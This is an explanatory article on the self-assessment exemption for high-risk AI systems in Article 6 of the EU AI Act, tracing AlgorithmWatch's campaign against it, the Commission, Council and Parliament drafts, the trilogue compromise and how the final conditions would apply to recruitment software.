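# AlgorithmWatch and the self-assessment of high-risk AI under Article 6 of the EU AI Act

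## How the AI Act decides which systems are high-risk, and how the exemption entered the drafts

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Article 6 sets out which systems count as high-risk. They can include software for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets welfare benefits. Under Article 6(3), however, a company that develops such software can conclude before release, without anyone's approval, that its product poses no significant risk of harm and is therefore not high-risk. This exemption is called the filter.

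The first draft of the law had no filter. The EU's governments and the European Parliament each added one to their own versions. In September 2023, AlgorithmWatch and 117 other organisations called on them to remove the filter. Their joint statement, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, was also signed and published by Amnesty International.

AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit organisation that studies automated decision-making, the use of software to make or prepare decisions about people, and campaigns for rules on it. It works from Berlin and Zurich, and its Swiss arm is AlgorithmWatch CH. Its spokespeople on the Act included Matthias Spielkamp, a co-founder and the executive director; Angela Müller, head of policy and advocacy during the negotiations and director of the Swiss arm; and Nikolett Aszódi, who worked on policy and advocacy. The filter was only one of their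 concerns. Müller and Spielkamp's press release of December 2023, *AI Act deal*, also described three years of work for compulsory assessments of a system's effect on fundamental rights and for public transparency about where authorities and companies use AI. Lawmakers granted much of that, but only for high-risk systems. Those protections no longer apply to a system that drops out of the class, which partly explains why a rule about classification mattered so much to the organisation.

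### What high-risk status means for a provider

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2023), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, described four tiers of risk in the proposal. The Commission wanted to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk systems could go on the market if they met a set of requirements. Chatbots, deepfakes and a few other systems would be subject only to light transparency duties. All other systems would be subject to no new legal duties, although the Commission hoped that voluntary codes of conduct would lead some companies to adopt the high-risk requirements.

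Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks throughout its life, test it, check the quality of the data behind it, document how it works, protect it against attack and make it possible for people to oversee it. The provider also has to register the system in an EU database, show before release that it meets the requirements (a "conformity assessment" in EU product law) and keep monitoring it afterwards. Some duties fall on the deployer, the company or authority that uses the system in its work (the Commission's and the Council's drafts said "user").

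National market surveillance authorities check compliance. Under the proposal, they could see confidential material, including source code, and restrict a system or have the provider withdraw or recall it. After a 2026 amendment, the high-risk rules for the sensitive uses at issue apply from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, an annotated copy of the law.

AlgorithmWatch objected to the self-assessment in the filter, where a provider decides whether the requirements apply to its system at all. The conformity assessment comes later, when a provider that has accepted that the requirements apply checks its product against them. Providers mostly do this check themselves too, so the Act relied on companies' own judgement from the start. In the Commission's proposal, only systems for biometric identification needed an outside body to assess them, and a company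 selling hiring software could do the assessment in-house.

### Two routes into the class

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to check the product. Typical examples are toys, lifts and medical devices. The filter has never applied to this route.

Article 6(2) covers systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for. It refers to Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The entries are fairly specific. The one on recruitment, for instance, names "screening or filtering applications".

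Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same ranking algorithm could therefore be high-risk in a product that sorts job applicants and free of duties in one that sorts holiday photographs.

In the Commission's design, lawmakers assessed risk once for each kind of use. They were to list a use if it threatened people's health, safety or fundamental rights, considering how severe and how probable the harm could be. The Commission could add uses later, after weighing factors such as how much people depend on the outcome, whether they are in a weak position relative to whoever runs the system, and how easily someone can reverse the result. Nobody had to repeat the assessment for a particular company's product, but the Council and the Parliament changed that.

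### Three drafts of one article

The Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, settled its position on 6 December 2022. The Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023. The Council's presidency later printed both next to the Commission's original in a working paper for the negotiations, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023). The three texts treat systems with an Annex III use as follows.

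| Draft | Operative words | Notice to an authority before release |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | They "shall also be considered high-risk" | No exemption to give notice of |
| Council, December 2022 | High-risk unless the output is "purely accessory in respect of the relevant action or decision" | None under Article 6 |
| Parliament, June 2023 | High-risk "if they pose a significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights | A "reasoned notification", with three months for the authority to object |

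Under the Commission's wording, a provider only had to determine whether its product's purpose was on the list. It could not avoid being classified as high-risk by arguing that its own product was harmless. Anyone who thought the list covered too much had to argue for shortening it.

The Council shortened the list slightly. According to the cover note to its position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), it removed three uses: deepfake detection by the police, crime analytics and checks on the authenticity of travel documents. It added critical digital infrastructure and life and health insurance, and kept recruitment on the list.

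But the Council also added what it called a "horizontal layer" on top of the whole list. Its press release, *Council of EU* (2022), said this was meant to leave out systems "not likely to cause serious fundamental rights violations or other significant risks". The test was how much a system's output counted in the decision it fed into.

In the Council's clause, "purely accessory" was followed by "not therefore likely to lead to a significant risk". The "therefore" suggests that low risk follows from the output's minor role, though a stricter reader could treat low risk as a second condition that the provider has to meet separately. The recital explaining the article said that output was accessory if it had "only negligible or minor relevance for human action or decision", and gave translation for information and the management of documents as examples.

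Under the recital, profiling should also "not typically" count as accessory, which left some room for exceptions. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, for example their work performance, finances or behaviour. The Commission was to set out the details in implementing acts, which are binding secondary rules, within a year of the law's entry into force.

The Parliament's test was directly about harm. A system with a listed use would now be high-risk only if it also posed a significant risk, which for critical infrastructure included a significant risk to the environment. Under the Parliament's recital, significance depended on the combined severity, intensity, probability and duration of the possible harm, and on whether it could affect one person, many people or a particular group. A severe but improbable harm to one person might qualify, as might a mild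 harm that was likely to affect a whole group for a long time. This test is much more open-ended than the Council's, because a provider can see from a product's design roughly what part its output is meant to play in a decision, but an estimate of harm also depends on who will use the product and on whom.

But the Parliament attached a notification procedure to this looser test. Its amendments required a provider that saw no significant risk in its system to notify the national supervisory authority and give reasons. If the provider meant to sell the system in two or more member states, it had to notify the AI Office, a new EU body the Parliament proposed. An authority that thought the system was misclassified had three months to object, and no reply counted as agreement. Each year the authorities were to report how many notifications they had received, in which areas, and what they had decided.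 Six months before the law entered into force, the Commission was to publish guidelines on what counts as a significant risk.

According to the Parliament's recital, the provider could put the system on the market at any time after notifying the authority, and the notification could be a single page. Under the amendment, a provider that did so before the three months were up faced a fine if its classification turned out to be wrong. A provider that waited out the three months avoided that fine even if its reasoning had been poor, but the authority could still intervene later if the system presented a risk.

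The Council kept high-risk status as the rule and allowed a fairly narrow exception, but its Article 6 let providers use the exception without telling anyone. The Parliament made significant risk a condition of high-risk status, which gave providers more grounds to dispute that status, but it required them to submit their argument to an authority.

### Software that sorts job applications

A company might sell employers a program that scores job applications against the advertisement and ranks them. A recruiter then starts reading from the top and decides whom to invite to interview.

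Under the Commission's draft, the program is high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III, whether or not a human recruiter is involved. Only the lawmakers who put recruitment on that list made any judgement about the program's risk.

Under the Council's draft, recruitment was still on the list, but the provider could ask whether the ranking was purely accessory to the choice of whom to invite. It was not, because a person may never read the application ranked two-hundredth. Scoring people on their fitness for a job also looks very much like profiling. A product that only files applications under the right vacancy, or translates them for the recruiter, would have a good claim to the exemption. The Council's clause did not say who should decide whether a system was exempt. In practice the provider would have decided, since it has to know before release which duties it must meet. If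 it wrongly concluded that its system was exempt, Article 6 would not have required it to tell any authority, and a market surveillance authority would have had to find the program some other way.

The Parliament also kept the screening of applications in Annex III and reworded only the neighbouring phrase about advertising vacancies. Under its draft, the provider asks whether the program poses a significant risk to applicants' rights. If it thinks not, perhaps because it has tested the scores for bias and expects recruiters to read well down the list, it must submit its reasons to a public authority. If it sells in both Germany and France, that authority is the AI Office. The provider can start selling the next day. An official who disagrees has three months to object and must explain why, and the provider can appeal. The provider therefore decides first, but a public body is told of the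 decision and can contradict it. How useful this check is depends on whether anyone at the authority has time to read the notification.

### From three drafts to one

A law of this kind passes only if the Parliament and the Council adopt the same text. Representatives of both negotiate that text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. Politicians settle the contested points, and between their meetings officials and experts from the three institutions go through the wording at what is called the technical level. The agreed text then goes back to the Parliament and the Council for formal approval.

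The first trilogue on the AI Act took place on 14 June 2023, immediately after the Parliament approved its negotiating mandate. The governments in the Council had adopted theirs unanimously, and the Parliament passed its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the procedure, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Parliament's vote covered hundreds of amendments to the whole law, so it is weak evidence of how members felt about Article 6. Both mandates contained an exemption, so by the summer of 2023 neither the Parliament nor the Council was asking for the Commission's original sentence, which AlgorithmWatch and its allies wanted back.

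## The case AlgorithmWatch and its allies made against self-assessment

AlgorithmWatch objected to the exemption while the Council was still drafting it. In the second half of 2022, when Czechia chaired the Council, AlgorithmWatch and ten other organisations addressed an open letter to Ivan Bartoš, the Czech minister for digitisation, and to the other governments' ministers. The letter, published in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society open letter demands to ensure fundamental rights protections*, covered many parts of the law, including the clause on "purely accessory" output. The organisations complained that providers would have to decide "in abstract" whether customers would use a system in an accessory way. The developer of a program that scores benefit claims, for example, cannot know whether a caseworker will treat the score as a hint or as the answer. The organisations asked the Council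 to delete the clause and keep the Commission's wording, but the Council adopted the clause that December.

By the following summer the Parliament's text had an exemption too. Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People's Rights* (2023) reports that 150 organisations published a statement on the whole Act on 12 July 2023. This time AlgorithmWatch was one of thirteen drafters, according to its *Final EU negotiations*. The organisations asked the negotiators to remove the "additional layer" from Article 6, and warned that this layer would give larger companies an incentive to "under-classify" their systems.

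The joint statement of 7 September dealt only with Article 6. AlgorithmWatch signed and published it, but European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, coordinated it, according to Statewatch's *Dangerous loophole in the AI Act must be closed to protect rights*. The signatories wanted lawmakers to reject both exemptions and restore the Commission's original language. They blamed the change on lobbying by "Big Tech and other industry players".

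In the full text, which Amnesty International published, they also made four predictions that don't appear in the version on AlgorithmWatch's own site. It would become highly uncertain which systems were high-risk. Member states would interpret the term differently, and the single market would fragment. National authorities would lack the resources to monitor developers' self-assessments. Unscrupulous developers would avoid the law's basic requirements, putting responsible ones at a disadvantage.

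Announcements of the statement give different numbers of signatories. The full list has 118 numbered entries, with AlgorithmWatch seventh. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, gave the same total by naming itself, EDRi and the digital rights group Access Now and adding 115 others. *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole and protect human rights* (2023), the press release by those three groups, gives "over 115", and Statewatch wrote "almost 120". AlgorithmWatch's heading, "Statement with 118 organizations", could mean 118 besides itself, which would be one too many. The real figure may be 117, because entries 115 and 116, "SYMBIOSIS" and a Greek school of political studies called Symbiosis, could be the same organisation.

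### Companies judging their own products

The signatories' main complaint was that companies the law was meant to bind would have a conflict of interest in deciding whether it applied to them. In their press release, EDRi, Access Now and BEUC added that companies have "profit incentives to understate the risks" of their systems. High-risk status costs money, so a provider that avoids it can undercut a competitor that accepts it. According to *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), the exemption in the final law "could become an essential way to avoid" the high-risk duties.

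appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, expected companies to be more cautious. In appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study of how the drafts would classify business software, it assumed that companies in doubt would tend to choose the high-risk category to be safe. But it also reported hearing from vendors that customers were very reluctant to use AI that might turn out to be high-risk. A vendor with such customers has a good reason to conclude that its product is exempt. Both effects are plausible, and neither appliedAI nor the signatories had data on which would be stronger.

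New York City offers a partial test of the signatories' argument. Since July 2023 its Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit, but employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), only nineteen audits appeared in the first six months. That is very few for a city of that size, as the argument would predict. But the count alone does not show whether the other employers dodged the law or were not covered by it. New York also left the decision to the users of the tools, whereas the EU drafts left it to the developers.

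The signatories overstated one part of this complaint when they wrote that a company could "unilaterally decide" whether the law applied to it. That was a fair description of the Council's draft but not of the Parliament's, which required companies to notify an authority. The signatories acknowledged this duty in an endnote but treated the two drafts as the same in their main text.

### Disagreement over "significant risk"

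The signatories also argued that the exemption's key terms were open to interpretation, which would make the law less certain. ALLAI, a Dutch responsible-AI organisation that did not sign the joint statement, made the same criticism of both "accessory" and "significant". ALLAI's *AIA Trilogue Topics* gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a flawed fraud-prediction system and wrongly pursued families. Political pressure and alleged institutional racism also played a part, so some people argued that the software was merely an "accessory" to the scandal. ALLAI feared that such a system could escape the high-risk class under either draft.

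The Council's draft would probably have covered this system because of its recital on profiling, though the provider could have argued that its case was an exception.

A study by appliedAI and several partner companies is good evidence that restoring the Commission's original draft, which had no filter, would have left a lot of uncertainty in place. They classified 106 AI systems used in business, mainly under that draft. They judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not decide on the other 40%. They did not know, for instance, what counted as a "safety component" in critical infrastructure, or how to distinguish allocating tasks to workers from merely recommending them. The percentages are rough because the sample came from public descriptions of AI products and the classifiers had an interest in clear, light rules.

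The results were much clearer for human resources, an area that mattered a great deal to AlgorithmWatch. appliedAI classified nine of the ten systems there as high-risk and was unsure about one. The list in Annex III was enough to classify these products fairly definitely, and adding a test of significant risk would have reopened the question of their classification.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) later tested how people cope with the final law, including the filter. For *Self-Service or Not?*, they built an online questionnaire that leads users through the classification rules and tried it on 78 employees of one large industrial company. In the first round, eleven people classified a real system from their own work while researchers watched. Only half of those who answered a follow-up survey said they felt confident applying the rules with the tool. In the second round, 21 of 67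 people reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about product-safety law, which concerns the route into the high-risk class that the filter does not affect.

This suggests that the filter is not the main source of confusion, at least in an industrial company. However, many of the systems in the first round were for uses such as factory automation, where the filter would seldom matter. Schnitzer and colleagues also measured confidence and difficulty. They did not test the signatories' prediction that people would classify the same system differently.

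The prediction that the single market would fragment was weaker. National authorities could have disagreed in later inspections, but under both drafts they would have had common rules or guidelines from the Commission.

### Whether authorities could check

AlgorithmWatch had worried about enforcement since the 2022 letter, in which the organisations criticised the Council for weakening a requirement that national authorities have enough permanent staff who understand fundamental rights. A year later, the joint statement's signatories expected those authorities to struggle to monitor self-assessments.

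Microsoft agreed that authorities would be short of resources, but argued that the Parliament's notification duty could therefore cause "enforcement challenges", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). The company wanted providers to do the assessment internally and show it to authorities only on request. Corporate Europe Observatory, which researches lobbying in Brussels, had itself signed the joint statement, but here it was quoting Microsoft.

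Under the Parliament's draft, an authority's silence counted as agreement, so an understaffed authority would have accepted every notification it failed to read. Microsoft's alternative would avoid a backlog of unread notifications, but an authority would have to learn that a product existed before it could ask for the file.

The Commission's draft would also have stretched authorities, because they would have had to check providers that certified their own compliance. But those providers had to register their systems and keep technical documentation, so inspectors would at least have had a list to start from. The signatories were right that the exemption made checking harder, though they gave no figures for how many staff the authorities had or would need.

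### Self-assessment in the Commission's own draft

The best reply to AlgorithmWatch and its allies is that the text they wanted back also relied on providers' judgement. It did not require anyone to check, before release, whether a company had correctly decided if its product had a use listed in Annex III. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) describes most of the conformity assessments that followed as "a kind of self-assessment and self-certification".

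The filter nevertheless gave providers a different kind of discretion. An inspector can learn from a sales brochure whether a program screens job applications. Judging whether it poses a significant risk to applicants requires knowing how well it works, for whom, and how recruiters use it, and the provider holds much of that information. The difference is partly one of degree, because some entries in Annex III are vague and the provider writes the brochure. For example, a company could describe a tool that assigns work as one that only recommends it.

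The bigger difference is that a provider must still manage risks, document the system and register it if it wrongly certifies its compliance, but has none of these duties if it wrongly exempts itself, and neither do its customers. Later in September 2023, AlgorithmWatch and more than 60 other organisations and networks signed a letter that made the point about customers, Amnesty International's *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*, drafted by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and two other groups. According to the letter, if a provider exempted its system, a public authority that used it would also escape its own obligations under the Act.

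Legal scholars have supported much of this criticism, but some are more critical of the Commission's draft than the signatories were. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, argue that the Act leaves critical regulatory tasks largely to providers "without adequate oversight". In their view, the Council's exemption diluted protection that was "already limited". They also object to the original design, which treated AI like a consumer product, relied on self-assessed conformity and gave no rights to the people affected. On this view, restoring the old Article 6 would have fixed only one of the law's weaknesses.

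*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) places the filter in a wider pattern. The Act mostly relies on lawmakers' general assessment of risk, but its criteria are often so abstract that a provider or deployer has to assess the risk of a particular system. For example, one of the Act's bans covers systems that exploit vulnerable people only if significant harm is reasonably likely, so somebody has to estimate that likelihood. The law therefore already required individual risk assessment outside the filter, but the signatories had good reason to resist it within the filter, where it could remove nearly all the other duties.

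### The evidence on lobbying

The signatories cited no evidence for their claim that industry had lobbied for the exemption. One of their two endnotes summarised the drafts, and the other pointed to the July statement, which had also complained, without giving evidence, of lobbying by large technology companies.

In February 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* cited earlier research showing that Big Tech had lobbied the Commission for self-assessment of high-risk systems when the Act was first being drafted. The group's November report, *Byte by byte*, gave examples of companies' positions on classification. Uber told the Commission it was "problematic" that all AI used in employment counted as high-risk, and asked for case-by-case assessment. Snap objected to classing biometric categorisation as high-risk, and Spotify raised concerns about the high-risk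 categories without saying which. Microsoft supported the Parliament's approach, except for the duty to notify.

The report also shows how much more access industry had than its critics. Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023 up to mid-October, 185 of them with companies or trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97, 84 of them with industry and 12 with civil society. But these figures cover AI in general, and most of the lobbying that Corporate Europe Observatory documented concerned foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

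There is solid evidence that companies pressed for more flexible classification, but much weaker evidence that they caused the exemption. Microsoft was commenting on a clause that the Parliament had already adopted, and none of these examples shows a government or a member of the Parliament taking the idea from a company. Corporate Europe Observatory itself wrote only that the industry's push "appears to have had some success".

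Lobbying over the details of the exemption continued into the autumn. On 23 October 2023 DOT Europe (2023), an industry group, published an open letter asking the trilogue negotiators to count profiling as high-risk only when it had significant legal effects on people, which would have let more systems use the exemption.

On the same day, AlgorithmWatch and eleven other organisations wrote to the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache. Their letter, Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), was about policing, migration, national security and fundamental rights impact assessments, and did not mention Article 6. It urged the negotiators to "defend the Parliament mandate", which contained one of the two exemptions that AlgorithmWatch had asked them to remove six weeks earlier.

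## The case for an exemption, and the compromise that became Article 6(3)

The Council of the EU and the Parliament both wanted an exemption because they thought a list of uses would cover too much. An entry such as recruitment covers any program with that purpose, whether it rejects applicants or renames their files. The Council argued in its 2022 position that within the listed uses "there may be systems that do not lead to a significant risk". In September 2023, the Council's Spanish presidency wrote in a draft recital that some tasks, such as labelling files, are so generic that their risks "are not increased through the use in a context listed in Annex III". For example, software that sorts documents by type is about as dangerous in a personnel department as in a warehouse. Under the Commission's original draft, though, only the personnel department's software could have needed risk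 management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment.

Lawmakers could instead have shortened Annex III or worded its entries more narrowly. But removing recruitment from the list would have exempted programs that rank people as well as those that label files. Lawmakers did sometimes write exceptions into single entries, as in the September text, which excluded fraud detection from the entry on credit scoring. Doing so throughout the list would have required them to foresee every harmless tool in eight areas. The list was also getting longer. By September, negotiators had provisionally agreed to add software that watches for cheating in exams and software that classifies emergency calls. Each new entry was likely to cover some minor tools too, which strengthened the case for a general exemption.

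The idea that duties should depend on risk did not always favour companies. The Council's position had exempted micro and small firms that built credit-scoring or insurance-pricing systems for their own use. The presidency now proposed to drop the exemption, because the effect on people's rights "would not depend on the size of the company".

Industry groups stressed the cost of compliance. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, publicised a study by Martin Ebers, a professor who concluded that the Act was not truly based on risk. According to CCIA, Ebers warned of "unjustified increases in compliance costs" and found too little empirical evidence behind the high-risk categories. The study came out after the negotiations, so Ebers was criticising a law that already contained the filter. Weak evidence for the categories also doesn't show that the exempted tools are harmless.

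All this supports an exemption, but not necessarily one that providers apply to themselves. The case for self-assessment is mostly practical. If an authority had to approve every file converter before release, the tools that the exemption was meant to spare would still face delay and paperwork. The provider also knows best what it built the product to do. AlgorithmWatch and its allies had already objected that a provider cannot know how customers will use the output, and that it profits from finding its own product exempt. The presidency's compromise relied on records and inspections instead of prior approval.

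### The trilogues of autumn 2023

The presidency sent its compromise to the member states' ambassadors in Brussels on 25 September. In the accompanying note, the Council of the EU described a "rule-exception approach". Systems with an Annex III use would be high-risk by default, and a provider could exempt its system if it met at least one of three criteria:

- it performed a narrow procedural task of low complexity;
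- it confirmed or improved an "accessory factor" of a human assessment without replacing that assessment;
- it performed a preparatory task for such an assessment.

A system that profiled people would always be high-risk. Providers that used the exemption would have to document their reasoning and register the system, and market surveillance authorities could carry out random checks and order corrections.

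In the compromise, the Council accepted registration and the Parliament gave up its notification procedure. A public body could look up an exempted system in the database but no longer had to consider each case.

According to the presidency, the remaining disagreement was that the Parliament wanted to change the three criteria to give providers "more flexibility". The Parliament had combined a loose test with notification in its draft, and it was still asking for the loose test after notification had been dropped. The presidency asked the ambassadors whether they could move towards the Parliament on this, and on 29 September they gave the presidency a revised mandate with "some flexibilities", according to a later Council of the EU note.

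Accounts of the next round, on 2 and 3 October in Strasbourg, conflict. The law firm Osborne Clarke reported in *Artificial intelligence* (2023) that negotiators had agreed on the "architecture" for classifying high-risk systems. The Council of the EU wrote that talks on the classification mechanism "proved inconclusive". Both could be right if the negotiators had accepted an exemption with conditions but were still arguing about the conditions. The Council's account is more reliable on whether there was a deal, because its presidency was at the talks and put the topic back on the agenda for 24 October.

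In between, the Parliament's own lawyers raised doubts in what the press reported as a critical legal opinion dated 13 October. Schmalenberger (2023), in *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'*, published the correspondence from a request for access to it. The Parliament replied that its Legal Service had not issued a formal opinion. The Parliament had found only an informal "non-paper" of that date on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III, which it then placed in its public register as EP-PE_AVS(2023)3467. A non-paper is a working document for discussion and does not commit the Legal Service as a formal opinion would.

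*EU's AI Act*, from the site Digital Watch, reported that the lawyers had criticised the exemptions but did not give their grounds, so it does not show whether they shared AlgorithmWatch's objections. It also reported that leading members of the Parliament then circulated a revised text that largely kept the exemption and added a fourth criterion, for systems that identify patterns in decisions. Systems that profile people stayed high-risk, and authorities could fine providers for misclassification.

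The negotiators agreed on the classification mechanism on 24 October, according to the Council of the EU. They left the bans, the exceptions for police and the rules for foundation models to the next round, on 6 December. So they settled the filter politically six weeks before the Act as a whole.

Two days later the deal still had gaps. Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023), a law firm's note, gave a "smart grammar checker" as an example of an exempt tool. It also asked what burden of proof a provider would have to meet, and reported that the Commission's wish for the power to modify the exemptions "remains open". By early November, the Parliament's negotiator Benifei was telling its committees that the Commission would have that power within limits, according to Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 November 2023* (2023).

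### What Article 6(3) to (8) requires

Article 6(2) of the adopted Act keeps the Commission's original rule that a system with an Annex III use is high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that "does not pose a significant risk of harm" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This wording combines the Parliament's test of harm with something like the Council's test of influence. Alone, it would be about as open-ended as the Parliament's draft, but the exemption applies where a system meets any one of four conditions. The table compares these conditions, and some of the surrounding rules, with the September compromise.

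| Point | Presidency's draft, September 2023 | Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural task | Narrow and "of low complexity" | Narrow |
| Improving human work | Confirms or improves an "accessory factor" of a human assessment, without replacing it | Improves the result of a human activity that is already complete |
| Decision patterns | No such condition | Detects patterns in decisions, or departures from earlier patterns |
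| Preparatory task | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Profiling | Always high-risk | Always high-risk |
| Commission's power over the conditions | May update them | May add or modify on evidence, must delete on evidence, may not lower overall protection |
| Database entry | Purpose, condition relied on, short reasons | The same, plus market status and countries |

The compromise gave providers some of the flexibility that the Parliament had wanted. It dropped the words "of low complexity", so a large language model could qualify for the exemption if its task is narrow enough. The condition on improving human work no longer limits a tool to an accessory factor, but it now requires a person to have finished the work first, which excludes software that writes the first draft.

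Recital 53 of the Act illustrates the condition on decision patterns with a tool that compares a teacher's marks with the teacher's earlier grading and flags anomalies. A tool fails the condition if it is meant to replace or influence the finished human assessment "without proper human review". A tool therefore seems to be allowed to influence the assessment if a proper review follows, though the Act does not define how thorough the review must be. A tool that checks one teacher's marking also arguably evaluates that teacher's work performance, in which case the rule on profiling would make it high-risk despite the recital.

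The Act is not entirely clear about how the four conditions relate to the general test of significant risk. Read literally, it lets a provider that meets one condition claim the exemption without estimating the harm separately. But the exemption is meant for systems without significant risk, so a careful provider would probably document both that the system meets a condition and that its risk is not significant. The Act is clearer about a harmless system that meets none of the conditions, which appears to remain high-risk. Article 6(6) lets the Commission add conditions when there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that such systems exist, a power it would hardly need if low risk were enough by itself.

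The profiling rule overrides all four conditions, without the limit to significant legal effects that DOT Europe had asked for.

Under Article 6(4), a provider that considers its system exempt must document its assessment before release, register the system in a database, and give the assessment to national authorities if they ask. It does not need approval, so it can start selling as soon as it has written the assessment and registered the system. Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with a comprehensive list of examples of systems that are and are not high-risk.

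The last three paragraphs of the article govern changes to the conditions. The Commission may add or modify conditions if there is evidence that listed systems without significant risk are being treated as high-risk. It must delete a condition if there is evidence that this is necessary to maintain protection. No change may reduce the Act's overall level of protection. The September draft had empowered the Commission to "update" the conditions without these requirements, so the final text is stricter on this point. In practice, much depends on who can produce the evidence. Providers know their own products and have a reason to collect examples of harmless ones, whereas evidence of harm from exempted systems has to come from people who may not know that the software exists.

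### Registration, checks and fines

The registration duty was supposed to deal with part of that problem. Annex VIII, Section B of the original Act, which Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces, requires the provider to enter its contact details and the system's trade name and intended purpose in the database. The provider must also name the condition it relies on for the exemption, summarise its grounds, and state whether the system is still on the market and in which member states. A journalist or a rejected applicant could find out that a company had exempted its product and roughly why, but only an authority could demand the full assessment.

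The public would see much less about systems in some areas. A bracketed proposal in the September draft would have freed exempted systems in biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration from registration. In November, according to the Council of the EU, the presidency suggested a secure, non-public database for high-risk systems used by law enforcement. The final Act put police, migration and border-control systems, including those that providers had exempted, in a non-public section of the database.

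Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority must evaluate a self-exempted system after release if it has "sufficient reason to consider" the system high-risk, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 80 Procedure for Dealing with AI Systems Classified by the Provider* explains. If the authority concludes that the provider was wrong, the provider must make the system meet the high-risk requirements. The authority informs the Commission and the other member states if people use the system outside its country. A provider that does not comply faces fines, and the authority can take provisional measures against the product, according to the European Commission's *Article 80*.

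The September draft already contained most of this, including two grounds for a fine, and the adopted article keeps both. An authority can fine a provider that fails to correct its system in time, or one that misclassified the system to get around the requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it on time pays no fine under either ground. That is reasonable when the conditions are this hard to interpret, but it also weakens the deterrent. A company with a doubtful case can exempt itself, write down a plausible reason and expect, at worst, to have to meet the requirements later. To fine it for misclassification, an authority would have to show that it intended to get around them.

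The procedure is stricter in one respect than the Parliament's, which treated the authority's silence as agreement. Under Article 80, the authority can question a classification years later, even if nobody read the database entry when it was filed. But it needs a reason to start, and unless someone complains, it will often have to find that reason in the entry itself.

### Three functions in one recruitment product

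The adopted Annex III entry on recruitment, as quoted by the German law firm SKW Schwarz, covers systems intended "to place targeted job advertisements, analyse or filter applications, and evaluate candidates". Suppose a vendor offers employers three functions for handling applications.

The first converts CVs that arrive as scans, PDFs and web forms into one standard layout. A general-purpose converter would probably fall outside Annex III, because it isn't intended for recruitment. If the vendor builds it for sorting job applications, it may be covered, but the vendor then has a good case that it performs a narrow procedural task. Recital 53 gives software that turns unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task. Under the September draft, the vendor might also have had to argue that a language model doing this work was "of low complexity".

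The converter can still harm applicants. If it regularly drops foreign qualifications because it doesn't recognise them, recruiters will reject people for lacking degrees they have. The condition is about the task the provider intends, so on the literal reading the vendor would keep its exemption despite a high error rate, though it might not if significant risk is a separate test. The vendor would also lose the exemption if the converter started to infer things about applicants, for example by labelling them "junior" or "senior" from their work history, since that begins to look like profiling.

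The second function polishes the language of a report that a recruiter has already written about an applicant. This improves a completed human activity, provided that the recruiter's judgement stays the same. Changing "he don't have experience in sales" to "he has no experience in sales" is fine. Software that turns a lukewarm report into an enthusiastic one alters the assessment and may influence who gets the job. If the software writes the report from a recording of the interview, there is no finished work to improve. The vendor could try to classify writing the report as a preparatory task, but a report on how well someone answered questions is very likely to involve profiling.

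The third function scores applicants against the job advertisement and ranks them. This is profiling, because it evaluates people from their personal data to predict how they would perform at work, so the function is high-risk however carefully the recruiter reads the list. The vendor might again describe the task as preparatory because a recruiter makes the final choice. Without the profiling rule, that would be a serious argument, and this would be the kind of consequential system AlgorithmWatch feared providers would exempt. The vendor also can't rely on a disclaimer in its terms of use if the design and marketing point to a listed use, as SKW Schwarz notes in its account of the Commission's guidelines.

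How the vendor packages the functions may therefore matter. If it sells all three as a single system, the ranking probably makes the whole product high-risk. If it sells them separately, it can exempt the converter and the language tool, and the database entry for each would name a condition and give a short reason. The ranking tool would have to meet all the high-risk requirements, unless the vendor decided that its scores were not profiling and exempted it too. The public would then have to rely mainly on the tool's database entry to notice that decision.

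## AlgorithmWatch's verdict and the later dispute over the safeguards

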